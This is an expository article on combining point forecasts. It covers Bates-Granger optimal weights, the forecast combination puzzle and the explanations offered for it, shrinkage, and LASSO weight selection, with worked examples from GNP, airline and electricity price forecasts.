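# Combining many forecasts with LASSO, principal components and shrinkage

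## What does it mean to combine forecasts, and why can a pool beat its members?

Forecast combination is the practice of merging several predictions of one quantity into a single prediction. The quantity may be next quarter's inflation, tomorrow's electricity price or the number of miles that airline passengers will fly. Each prediction is a point forecast, a single number that the forecaster states in advance, and the forecasts of the same quantity together form the pool. Write N for the number of forecasts in the pool, f(i,t) for the value that forecast i gives for period t, and y(t) for the outcome. The usual combination is a weighted sum,

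c(t) = w(1) f(1,t) + w(2) f(2,t) + … + w(N) f(N,t),

and methods differ mainly in how they arrive at the weights w(i). The simple average sets every weight to 1/N and needs no record of past performance.

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weight-judging competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the animal's actual weight. The modern literature starts with Bates and Granger's 1969 paper *The Combination of Forecasts*. Bates and Granger observed that people with two forecasts of the same event often try to find out which is better and discard the other. They argued that this is unwise if the aim is accuracy, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may draw on variables that the other forecast ignores,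 or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They were more cautious about the second case, where combining does not always improve on the better forecast.

### Where pools come from

Many pools combine forecasts from different models. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, used forecasts of United States gross national product (GNP) from four large econometric models, run by Wharton, Chase, Data Resources and the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. Other pools combine people's forecasts. Robert Eggert of Blue Chip Economic Enterprises has published consensus macroeconomic forecasts since 1976, and Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reported that they were reputed to be among the most accurate available.

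A pool can also come from one model estimated on different stretches of past data, called calibration windows. A short window adapts quickly when the market changes but gives noisy estimates, while a long one gives steadier estimates that may be out of date. Instead of choosing one window, Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022), in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, estimated the same electricity price model on every window length from 56 to 728 days, which yields 673 forecasts for each hour of the next day. The practice continues in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), which uses the average over all 673 windows, and the average over six hand-picked ones, as benchmarks.

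### How errors cancel

Bates and Granger illustrated the gain from combining with two sets of monthly forecasts of the passenger miles flown in 1953. One used exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent months the most weight, and the other used a Box-Jenkins model, which projects a series from its own past. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors. In July exponential smoothing was 24 too high and Box-Jenkins was 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so their average was 21 too low. Over the year, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared errors, was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box-Jenkins and 150 for the simple average of the two.

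The cancelling was far from complete because the two series of errors have a correlation of about 0.55, meaning the forecasts tended to miss in the same direction. Uncorrelated errors of the same size would have lowered the MSFE of the average to 96.

Armstrong's 2001 chapter *Combining forecasts* gathered 30 empirical comparisons in which the simple average reduced error by about 12.5% on average, with a range from 3% to 24%. These reductions are relative to the typical member of the pool, which is easier to beat than the best member. But nobody knows beforehand which member will be best, and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that combinations have frequently done better on average than the model that looked best in advance. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, points out that people who select one model ignore the evidence in the others and typically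 end up too confident, a problem that the accuracy figures do not show.

### The optimal weights

Let two forecasts have errors e1 and e2, both zero on average, with variances σ1² and σ2² and correlation ρ. Give the first forecast weight w and the second 1 − w. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combination is the same weighted average of the two errors, w·e1 + (1 − w)·e2, and its variance is

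w²σ1² + (1 − w)²σ2² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ1σ2.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that Bates and Granger proposed:

w* = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2).

With this weight, the combination can never have a larger error variance than the better forecast, because the minimisation includes the option of using that forecast alone (w = 1 or w = 0). If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to w* = σ2²/(σ1² + σ2²), so each forecast is weighted in inverse proportion to its error variance.

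Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 4. Their simple average has error variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. The optimal weights are 0.8 on the better forecast and 0.2 on the other. They give a variance of 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, so the weighted pool beats both forecasts.

If the variances are instead 1 and 1.5, the simple average has a variance of 2.5/4 = 0.625, and the optimal weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.60. Both are far below the variance of either forecast alone, and they differ by about 4%. With uncorrelated errors, the simple average of two forecasts beats the better one as long as the larger variance is less than three times the smaller. The 1953 airline forecasts resemble the second example. Weights computed with hindsight, 0.47 on exponential smoothing and 0.53 on Box-Jenkins, would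 have lowered the MSFE only from 150.0 to 149.9.

For N forecasts, collect the error variances and covariances in an N × N matrix Σ and the weights in a column w. The variance of the combined error is w'Σw, where the prime turns a column into a row. At the minimum, subject to the weights summing to one, Σw has to be the same number in every row: otherwise a small transfer of weight from one forecast to another would still lower the variance. So w is proportional to Σ⁻¹1, where 1 stands for a column of N ones, and rescaling it to sum to one gives

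w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1'Σ⁻¹1).

The formula assumes unbiased forecasts. If some forecasts run systematically high or low, the matrix of average products of errors can replace Σ, as in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026). Its diagonal holds each forecast's mean squared error, which includes bias.

The forecaster doesn't know Σ and has to estimate it from past errors. It contains N(N + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 3 for two forecasts, 10 for four, 5,050 for a hundred and 226,801 for the 673 electricity price forecasts. The resulting weights are optimal only for the estimated Σ, and in practice the simple average often beats them. Economists call this recurring finding the forecast combination puzzle.

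### Weights as regression coefficients

Granger and Ramanathan showed in their 1984 paper *Improved methods of combining forecasts* that ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, can do the estimating. Regress past outcomes on past forecasts,

y(t) = w(1) f(1,t) + … + w(N) f(N,t) + error,

and force the coefficients to sum to one. Under that constraint the residual in each period is the weighted sum of the individual errors, so the regression minimises the same expression w'Σw with the sample estimate in place of Σ. The coefficients are therefore identical to the estimated Bates-Granger weights. For two forecasts this takes a single line: y − f2 = w(f1 − f2) + error, and the slope is the weight on the first forecast.

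When forecasts are combined by regression, the weights can be constrained to sum to one or left unconstrained. Granger and Ramanathan compared a constrained regression, an unconstrained one, and an unconstrained one with an added constant, which absorbs any bias in the forecasts. They recommended the last and supported it with forecasts of quarterly hog prices. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restrictions can improve predictions, and found small gains from imposing them when combining GNP forecasts.

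*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for making the weights sum to one, taken from earlier work by the econometrician Francis Diebold. If the weights sum to 0.95, the combined forecast's error includes 5% of the outcome itself. When the outcome drifts slowly up and down, so does that part of the error, even if the individual forecasts' errors have no such pattern.

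### Near-duplicates and short histories

Regression coefficients become erratic when the explanatory variables are nearly duplicates of one another, which is called collinearity. Forecasts of the same quantity are almost always similar, so the problem is severe in combination regressions. For the earlier pair of forecasts, with error variances 1 and 1.5, the optimal weights are 0.96 and 0.04 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9 they are 1.35 and −0.35, and at 0.95 they are 1.95 and −0.95. A small change in the correlation, which the forecaster can estimate only roughly, moves the second weight from about zero to almost minus one.

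A negative weight can improve a combined forecast when two forecasts share most of their error and one is worse, because subtracting some of the worse one removes part of the shared error. However, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights emerge when highly correlated forecasts have similar variances, and that the estimated weights then have large variances.

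Clemen and Winkler combined forecasts from four GNP models whose errors had pairwise correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. In one extreme case, they estimated the weights from only five past quarters, and the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The combined forecast of GNP growth was −9.0%, although the four individual forecasts lay between 3.3% and 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%.

The pool of forecasts from different calibration windows is even harder to combine. Extending a window from 727 to 728 days hardly changes the model, so the forecasts from long windows are almost identical, as Uniejewski and Maciejowska note. The few distinct forecasts come from short windows and are typically less accurate.

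If N exceeds T, the number of past periods available for estimating the weights, the regression has no unique solution. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the past outcomes exactly, including their chance fluctuations, and the estimated Σ has no inverse to put into the formula. Uniejewski and Maciejowska estimate weights on the latest 182 days, so for each hour of the day they have 182 outcomes and 673 forecasts.

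### Shrinkage

The general remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated weights toward a fixed target so that they react less to accidents of the sample. In its simplest form the forecaster uses

(1 − s) × estimated weight + s × target weight,

with s somewhere between 0 and 1. The target is usually zero or 1/N. The pull introduces bias, because the target is seldom exactly right, and in exchange the weights vary less from sample to sample.

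The same two forecasts illustrate how the exchange can reduce error. Suppose the true error correlation is 0.8, but an unlucky sample gives an estimate of 0.95. The forecaster then chooses weights of 1.95 and −0.95, and the combination has a true error variance of 1.52, compared with 1.11 for the simple average. Moving the estimated weights halfway to equal weights, to 1.22 and −0.22, lowers the variance to 1.04, close to the 1.00 that the correct weights would achieve.

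Clemen and Winkler tried a version of this on their GNP forecasts. They started from the belief that the four models were equally accurate and equally correlated, and treated that belief as equivalent to a certain number of past observations. The larger the number, the closer the weights come to 1/4 each. The table gives the resulting MSFE for nominal GNP growth, with the unshrunk weights estimated from the latest 20 quarters.

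| Weights | One quarter ahead | Three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated, no shrinkage | 25.28 | 42.19 |
| Shrunk, belief worth 4 observations | 21.62 | 38.66 |
| Shrunk, belief worth 20 observations | 19.24 | 41.33 |
| Shrunk, belief worth 100 observations | 18.40 | 43.10 |
| Simple average | 18.17 | 43.76 |

One quarter ahead, more shrinkage was always better, and the simple average was best. Three quarters ahead, light shrinkage beat both no shrinkage and the simple average. The exact ranking is not very reliable because the results cover one variable over about 25 quarters, but they show that the right amount of shrinkage has to be found empirically and can differ even between two horizons of the same series.

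Some restrictions on the weights also amount to shrinkage. Zou and colleagues explain that requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one has the same effect as reducing certain entries of the estimated Σ and then applying the unrestricted formula. Other methods penalise large coefficients in the combination regression. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, which shrinks them all without dropping any, while LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values and sets some to exactly zero. Another approach is to summarise the pool in a few uncorrelated series, called principal components, and estimate weights only for those.

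### Measuring accuracy

A rule with many free weights will look good on the data used to estimate them. Researchers therefore test out of sample, estimating the weights on one stretch of data and scoring the combined forecast on periods not used in the estimation. Clemen and Winkler scored all their rules this way, on the same occasions. Uniejewski and Maciejowska had 1,826 days of prices. They calibrated the price model on the first 728 days and estimated the first set of weights on the next 182. They then moved both windows forward a day at a time and scored the forecasts on the remaining 916 days.

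The two most common scores are the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors regardless of sign, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the MSFE. Both are in the units of the forecast quantity, but squaring makes RMSE more sensitive to a few large errors. For the 1953 airline data, the simple average has an MAE of 10.3 and an RMSE of 12.2, compared with 11.8 and 13.7 for the Box-Jenkins forecasts.

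A lower score in one test period may be luck. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two inflation forecasts with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. One of them has to score better in any given sample, even if they are equally accurate in the long run. The Diebold-Mariano test, from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995), checks whether the average difference in loss (such as squared or absolute error) is too large to attribute to chance. The test statistic is that average divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

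The test averages over the whole period, so it can miss a case in which one forecast is better in the first half and the other in the second (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026, *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*). The Giacomini-White test (2006) checks whether information available at the time could have been used to predict which of two methods would be more accurate next. It can therefore favour different methods at different dates, even when the two are equally accurate on average.

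## Why is the simple average so hard to beat?

If the forecaster knew Σ, optimal weights would never do worse than the simple average, but estimated weights regularly do. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing weighting schemes for forecasts of output growth in seven countries. In Steel's summary, the best schemes were often those whose weights changed little or not at all with the data. Consensus Economics, which collects and sells combined forecasts, also uses simple averages, according to *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025).

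One identity puts most of the explanations on a common scale. Write w* for the optimal weights. For any other weights w that sum to one, the extra error variance compared with w* is

(w − w*)'Σ(w − w*).

Expanding the error variance w'Σw around the optimal weights w* gives w*'Σw* + (w − w*)'Σ(w − w*). The cross term is zero because the entries of Σw* are all equal and the entries of w − w* sum to zero. For two forecasts, with w and w* now denoting the weight on the first, the second term is (w − w*)² times the variance of e1 − e2, so the penalty grows with the square of the error in the weight.

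Equal weights miss the optimal weights w* by a fixed amount, while estimated weights miss them by an amount that changes from sample to sample. Misses in opposite directions do not cancel, because the loss depends on their squares. In the earlier example, with variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the optimal weight on the first forecast was 0.96. The unlucky estimate of 1.95 missed it by 0.98 and the equal weight by only 0.46, so the estimate raised the error variance above its minimum by about four and a half times as much. The simple average is more accurate whenever its weights are closer to the optimum than the estimated weights are.

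### What it costs to estimate the weights

The best-known explanation is that weights estimated from a finite sample contain error. Smith and Wallis (2009) make this argument in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* and support it with simulations and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's empirical studies.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out the algebra. Split the estimated weight into its average value w̄ and a deviation d that varies from sample to sample. The error of the combination is then

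w̄e1 + (1 − w̄)e2 + d(e1 − e2).

If d is independent of the errors in the period being forecast, the last term adds var(d) × var(e1 − e2) to the variance. Weights and forecasts that come from the same data are usually correlated, which can bias the combination even when both forecasts are unbiased. The textbook guarantee that the combination is at least as good as its best member holds for fixed weights but not for estimated ones.

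Least squares gives the size of the cost. A combination regression whose weights sum to one has N − 1 free coefficients. Suppose the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed, independent over time and stable in their variances and correlations. The expected squared error in a new period is then

(T − 1)/(T − N)

times what the optimal weights would give. With 40 past periods the factor is 39/35, or 1.11, for five forecasts and 39/20, or 1.95, for twenty. Estimating twenty weights from ten years of quarterly data therefore nearly doubles the expected squared error. Clemen and Winkler's extreme case, with four GNP forecasts and five quarters, has a factor of 4.

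Under these ideal conditions, the relative loss of accuracy from estimating the weights depends only on the number of weights and the amount of data, not on the correlation between the forecasts. Near-duplicate forecasts make the estimated weights vary widely, but that variation is multiplied by the difference between the forecasts, which is small.

Real conditions are often worse than the ideal. For Clemen and Winkler's weights, estimated from 20 quarters, the factor is 19/16, or 1.19. But one quarter ahead, those weights had an MSFE 39% above the simple average's, so the estimation error expected under ideal conditions explains at most half of the gap. Some of the rest may be luck, since there were only about 25 test quarters. Instability may also contribute. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) points to work by David Hendry and Michael Clements on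 forecasting models that are all misspecified. If the economy then shifts abruptly, weights fitted to the old data can do worse than equal weights.

Claeskens and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulation. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined two forecasts, one based on the latest value and the other on the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations, both with the full Bates-Granger formula and with a shortcut that ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. They ran each setting a million times. The table gives the error variance for five of the settings.

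| Average weight that the full formula put on the first forecast | Simple average | Inverse-variance weights | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (the true optimum is 0.50) | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.34 | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 0.27 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.23 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 0.19 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first row equal weights are optimal, and the full formula does 3.5% worse, close to the 3.6% implied by the factor 29/28. The formula matches equal weights when the best weight is roughly a quarter, and beyond that it beats them by up to 16%. The shortcut loses almost nothing in the first row and achieves most of the formula's gain in the last. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the covariances when estimating weights.

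A better estimator cannot remove all the error that comes from estimating weights. Qian and colleagues draw on a result by Yuhong Yang about the smallest extra error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. When T is large, this extra error grows roughly in proportion to N if the aim is to find the best weighted combination, but with the logarithm of N if the aim is only to match the best single forecast. They call these aims combining for improvement and combining for adaptation. If one forecast is already about as good as any combination could be, estimating a full set of weights adds the larger error without any benefit.

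### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the optimal weights would improve little on the simple average. With five forecasts and 200 periods, estimating the weights makes the combined forecast about 2% worse, so estimated weights would easily win if the simple average were 10% worse than the optimum. The second explanation is that the simple average is usually closer to the optimum than that.

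Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, splits each forecast error into a shock that nobody could have foreseen, which is common to all forecasts, and a part that belongs to the individual forecaster. If the shared shock has variance s² and the individual parts have covariance matrix Σ̃, the combined error variance for weights that sum to one is

s² + w'Σ̃w.

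The weights don't affect s², so the optimal weights are the same whatever the size of the shared shock. But s² is part of both methods' total error, so the larger it is, the smaller the percentage by which good weights can reduce that error.

Elliott illustrated this with three forecasts whose individual errors have variances of 1, 5 and 5 and covariances of 0.2. The optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, far from one third each. He simulated 80 periods, estimated the weights on the first 40, then updated them each period. In the table, the first column of percentages follows from the formula and the other two come from his simulation.

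| Standard deviation of the shared shock | Extra squared error of the simple average, against known weights | Against estimated weights | Samples in which a test rejects equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | 3.3% | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | 1.1% | −2.5% | 18% |

Once the shared shock has a standard deviation of 4, the simple average is more accurate, even though the optimal weights are as unequal as before. A statistical test still rejects equal weights in more than a third of the samples. A forecaster can therefore find convincing evidence that the weights should differ and still lose accuracy by using unequal weights.

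Two forecasts with perfectly opposite errors would combine into a perfect one, so limiting the possible gain from optimal weights requires some restriction on the errors. Elliott looked for realistic restrictions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of forecasts for the United States economy. For real GDP, the error variances of any two forecasters tended to be similar, and only one of 1,229 pairs had negatively correlated errors. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (2011), he therefore assumed equal variances, correlations of zero or more, and optimal weights of zero or more. Under those assumptions, the simple average is at most 11% worse than the optimal weights for three forecasts and at most 25% worse for four.

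In the worst case for three forecasts, two have uncorrelated errors with variance 1, and the third has an error with the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. The optimal combination averages the first two, gives the third no weight and has an error variance of 1/2. The simple average has an error variance of 5/9, which is 11% higher. If the first two errors have a correlation of 0.4 and the third forecast still gets no weight in the optimal combination, the loss is below 5%. Most pairs in the survey had correlations higher than 0.4.

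Elliott and Liao find the same pattern in larger pools. The simple average does worst when the best combination is an equal-weighted average of only some of the forecasts and the ones left out are nearly identical to one another. They simulated eight such forecasts, with weights estimated from 100 periods. When the best combination used only two of the eight, the mean squared error was 1.375 with known weights, 1.480 with estimated weights (which matches the factor 99/92) and 1.552 with the simple average. When the best combination left out only one, the simple average did better than estimated weights, with an error of 1.117 against 1.191.

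Such worst cases are rare among the matrices that meet the restrictions. Elliott and Liao drew correlation matrices at random, with shared and individual errors of equal variance, and the simple average was less than 5% worse than the optimal weights for the vast majority. With seven forecasts and 100 periods, nearly all the possible gains from optimal weights were smaller than the expected loss in accuracy from estimating them. With 200 periods, about 90% still were.

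The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the optimal weights are not negative. For seven forecasts and 100 periods, the simple average scored 1.427 against 1.495 for estimated weights with that assumption, and 1.469 against 1.398 without it (lower is better). The survey data support similar variances and positive correlations, but they do not directly support the assumption about weights. Elliott's 2011 paper justifies it partly by the simple average's good empirical record, which is close to assuming the answer. *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out that the analysis also assumes that the forecasts are unbiased.

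For his 2011 paper, Elliott used the survey to compare the simple average directly with estimated weights. He formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, estimated weights on the first two thirds of each group's record and scored them on the rest. The simple average won in 64% of the groups. Elliott and Liao later required more than 40 common quarters, which left 6,648 groups, and the simple average won in about half. A drop is expected because longer records should help estimated weights, but the two studies also cover different periods. The groups are not independent tests, because the same forecasters appear in many of them and the same recessions in most.

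Elliott's 2011 paper includes a compromise that follows from the worst case. The method averages every subset of forecasts and uses the average with the lowest past error. It was the worst of three methods in only 12% of the 9,015 groups, compared with 29% for the simple average and 59% for estimated weights.

### When equal weights are exactly optimal

The gain is exactly zero when the optimal weights are equal, and Elliott's 2011 paper gives the condition. An eigenvector of a matrix is a column that the matrix only rescales. Equal weights are optimal if and only if the column of ones, 1, is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning Σ1 = c1 for some number c. The proof assumes that Σ has an inverse and takes three lines:

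1. If Σ1 = c1, then Σ⁻¹1 = (1/c)1, and rescaling this to sum to one gives w* = (1/N)1.
2. Conversely, if w* = (1/N)1, then Σ⁻¹1 = k1 for some number k, because w* is proportional to Σ⁻¹1.
3. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives 1 = kΣ1, so Σ1 = (1/k)1.

Entry i of Σ1 is the sum of row i of Σ, which is forecast i's error variance plus the covariances of its error with all the other errors. This sum equals N times the covariance between forecast i's error and the error of the simple average. Equal weights are optimal when this covariance is the same for every forecast.

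The simple average is optimal when every row of the forecast errors' covariance matrix has the same sum. With two forecasts, this only requires equal variances. With three, the correlations must also be equal. With four or more, the correlations can differ. For example, suppose four forecasters with equal error variances sit around a table, and their errors have one correlation between neighbours and another between those sitting opposite. The row sums are still equal.

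The simple average can be optimal even when the error variances differ. Suppose three forecasts have error variances of 1, 1 and 1.2, with a covariance of 0.7 between the first two and 0.5 between each of them and the third. Each row of the covariance matrix sums to 2.2, so equal weights are optimal. The third forecast is less accurate, but its errors are less correlated with the others, and the two effects cancel.

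Real error matrices will seldom meet the condition exactly, but it still matters. Because the penalty is quadratic, a matrix that nearly meets the condition leaves almost nothing to gain from unequal weights, as in the earlier example with variances 1 and 1.5 and uncorrelated errors. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the condition the "Golden Criterion" and use it to decide how far to move toward equal weights when forecasting the equity premium, the return on shares above that on Treasury bills. They say earlier work missed the criterion, although Elliott stated and proved it in 2011.

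In a large pool, the simple average can be close to optimal without meeting the condition. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of Σ̃, which measures the strongest pattern in the individual errors, stays below some limit L as the pool grows. The individual errors then add at most L/N to the variance of the simple average, which shrinks to zero. Optimal weights cannot reduce the variance below s², the variance of the shared shock, so both methods approach s². This result fails if a fixed share of the forecasters copy one another, because their common error does not average out.

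### Estimating the models first and the weights second

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that two-step estimation causes the puzzle. Nearly everyone estimates each forecasting model separately and then estimates weights for the finished forecasts.

One proposed explanation is that tests have trouble detecting differences between methods. Near the optimal weights the loss is almost flat, so different weights produce almost the same accuracy, and noise in the test period hides the small differences. Frazier and colleagues prove that the standard test reliably detects a difference between two sets of weights only if the gap between them is large compared with T^(−1/4), where T is the number of observations. Halving the smallest detectable gap would therefore take about 16 times as much data.

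Their simulations show how weak the test of equal weights can be. In one, the best weight on the first forecast was 0.25, yet the test failed to reject equal weights more than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. In another, the best weight was only slightly different from one half. With 5,000 observations and squared-error loss, the standard test rejected equal weights in 1% of samples, compared with 65% for a version that allows for the two steps.

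This helps to explain why studies so often report no significant difference, but not why the simple average often has the lower error, as in Clemen and Winkler's results. To explain that, we still need the variance that Claeskens and colleagues show is added by estimating the weights. The two explanations are compatible, because Frazier and colleagues show that the addition is too small to affect the test statistic in large samples. With two forecasts, the addition is 3.6% at 30 observations and 0.1% at 1,000.

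The other claim is that estimating everything at once gives a better forecast. Qian and colleagues use a setting that makes the reason visible. The outcome is the sum of two variables, x1 + x2, plus noise, and each of two models uses only one of the variables. Suppose x1 and x2 are uncorrelated with variance 1. Estimated separately, the models forecast x1 and x2, and their simple average is (x1 + x2)/2, which misses half of the predictable part. If the forecaster chooses the coefficients to make the average accurate, the models forecast 2x1 and 2x2. Each is now a poor forecast by itself, but their average is x1 + x2, the best possible. (Here weights free to sum to two would do as well. When each model has several variables, rescaling the finished forecasts is generally not enough.)

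Frazier and colleagues prove that the one-step combination beats any two-step one, including the simple average, with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. They tested this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, using two models of changing volatility. They used 3,783 days from 1990 to 2004 for estimation and 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019 to score the forecasts. Each forecast covered the whole distribution of returns and scored higher the more probability it gave to what happened. Weights estimated in the usual way were not significantly better than equal weights (p = 0.83), but the one-step combination was (p < 0.0001).

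Joint estimation is often impractical. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes difficult when there are many parameters, and it is impossible when the forecasts come from firms that do not share their models or from people, as in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The theorem also applies as the sample grows. Two volatility models with 15 years of daily data are close to that case, but jointly estimating twenty models on 40 quarters would involve far more coefficients than the twenty weights, and estimating those weights alone already nearly doubles the error. In the example with x1 and x2, joint estimation amounts to fitting one larger model, so the forecaster is no longer pooling forecasts in the usual sense.

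### When estimated weights should win

The first two explanations together determine how many past periods, T, estimated weights need to beat the simple average. Let g be the proportion by which the simple average's squared error exceeds that of the optimal weights. Estimated weights have the lower expected error when 1 + g is larger than (T − 1)/(T − N), that is, when T exceeds N + (N − 1)/g. The table gives this threshold under the ideal conditions described above.

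| Forecasts in the pool | g = 2% | g = 5% | g = 10% | g = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 43 | 23 | 11 |
| 5 | 205 | 85 | 45 | 21 |
| 10 | 460 | 190 | 100 | 46 |
| 20 | 970 | 400 | 210 | 96 |

With quarterly data and a possible gain of 5% from optimal weights, estimated weights need 21 years of shared history to beat the simple average of five forecasts, and a century for twenty forecasts. Elliott's 11% limit on the gain for three forecasts implies that, under his restrictions, estimated weights cannot be expected to beat the simple average with fewer than 21 periods. For hourly or daily data, the required histories are short, provided the weights stay stable that long.

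The small-gains argument also implies that estimated weights should do better where outcomes are easier to predict, because the shared shock is smaller. Elliott expects this to favour short horizons. In Clemen and Winkler's GNP forecasts, however, estimated weights did much worse than the simple average one quarter ahead and slightly better three quarters ahead. The test was short, so it is only weak evidence against the prediction.

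The composition of the pool should matter as well. Estimated weights do better against the simple average when a few forecasts are much better than the rest, when some errors offset others, or when the optimal weights include negative ones. Qian and colleagues note that researchers and survey participants usually discard bad forecasts before anyone combines them, which favours the simple average. They also suspect some publication bias, since people seldom emphasise the simple average when it does badly. One useless forecast can make the average of an unscreened pool much worse. Qian and colleagues give the example of averaging a correct model's forecast with a constant. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the noise, the average has an expected squared error 25% higher than the correct model's.

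The eigenvector condition predicts that estimated weights can improve on equal weights only where the row sums of Σ differ clearly; unequal variances or unequal correlations alone are not enough. The two-step account implies that any advantage of estimated weights will rarely be statistically significant in samples of a few hundred, and that larger improvements have to come from re-estimating the models.

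The 673 electricity price forecasts are a hard case for both the simple average and estimated weights. Many are near-copies from long calibration windows, and these dominate the simple average, much as in Elliott and Liao's worst case. There are also far more forecasts than days available for estimation, so a forecaster who wants unequal weights has to restrict them first.

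## How does LASSO choose and weight forecasts?

LASSO, the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", restricts the weights by adding a penalty to the combination regression. It picks the weights that minimise

sum over t of [y(t) − w(1) f(1,t) − … − w(N) f(N,t)]² + λ (|w(1)| + … + |w(N)|).

LASSO chooses the weights that minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the sum of squared errors over the T past periods. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a larger λ penalises large weights more heavily. Robert Tibshirani introduced the method in 1996. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, write the same problem as minimising the squared errors while keeping the sum of |w(i)|^q below a limit c, where w(i) is the weight on forecast i. Setting q = 1 gives LASSO and q = 2 gives ridge regression.

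### Why the absolute value gives exact zeros

Start with a single forecast f. Write S for the sum of its squared values over the past periods and b for its least-squares coefficient, which is the sum of f(t)y(t) divided by S. The squared errors then equal S(w − b)² plus a constant, so LASSO minimises

S(w − b)² + λ|w|.

Suppose b is positive. For positive w the derivative is 2S(w − b) + λ, which is zero at w = b − λ/(2S). If that value is negative, the expression rises in both directions from zero, and the minimum is at w = 0. Negative b works the same way with the signs reversed. So

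- w = b − λ/(2S) if b is above λ/(2S),
- w = 0 if b lies between −λ/(2S) and λ/(2S),
- w = b + λ/(2S) if b is below −λ/(2S).

Statisticians call this the soft-threshold rule. Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996) points out that David Donoho and Iain Johnstone had proposed a rule of the same form for wavelet coefficients, which are used in signal processing.

Ridge instead minimises S(w − b)² + λw², which gives w = bS/(S + λ). This multiplies every coefficient by the same fraction, so the weight is zero only if b is zero.

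LASSO and ridge differ in how they penalize weights very close to zero. Moving the weight from zero to a tiny positive number ε reduces the squared errors by about 2Sbε. The LASSO penalty rises by λε, which is more than this reduction if 2Sb is below λ, however small ε is. The ridge penalty rises by only λε², which is less than the reduction if ε is small enough.

With 20 quarters of growth forecasts near 2%, S is about 80. If λ = 8, the LASSO threshold is 8/(2 × 80) = 0.05. LASSO then shrinks least-squares coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.04 to 0.95, 0.45 and 0, while ridge shrinks them to 0.91, 0.45 and 0.036.

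The rule applies to each forecast separately if the forecasts are uncorrelated, meaning that the products f(i,t)f(j,t) sum to zero over t for every pair. The squared errors then split into one term S(i)(w(i) − b(i))² per forecast. Forecasts of the same quantity are far from meeting this condition. Principal components do meet it, which is one reason to apply LASSO to them instead of to the forecasts.

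### Coordinate descent

For correlated forecasts there is no such formula, but a computer can apply the soft-threshold rule to one weight at a time. This is coordinate descent:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Take one forecast, and subtract from the outcomes whatever the other forecasts contribute at their current weights.
3. Regress the remainder on that forecast alone, and apply the soft-threshold rule to the coefficient.
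4. Go on to the next forecast, and keep cycling through the pool until the weights stop changing.

No step can raise the objective. The procedure also cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best, because the objective is convex (bowl-shaped) and the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight.

### From no penalty to a very large one

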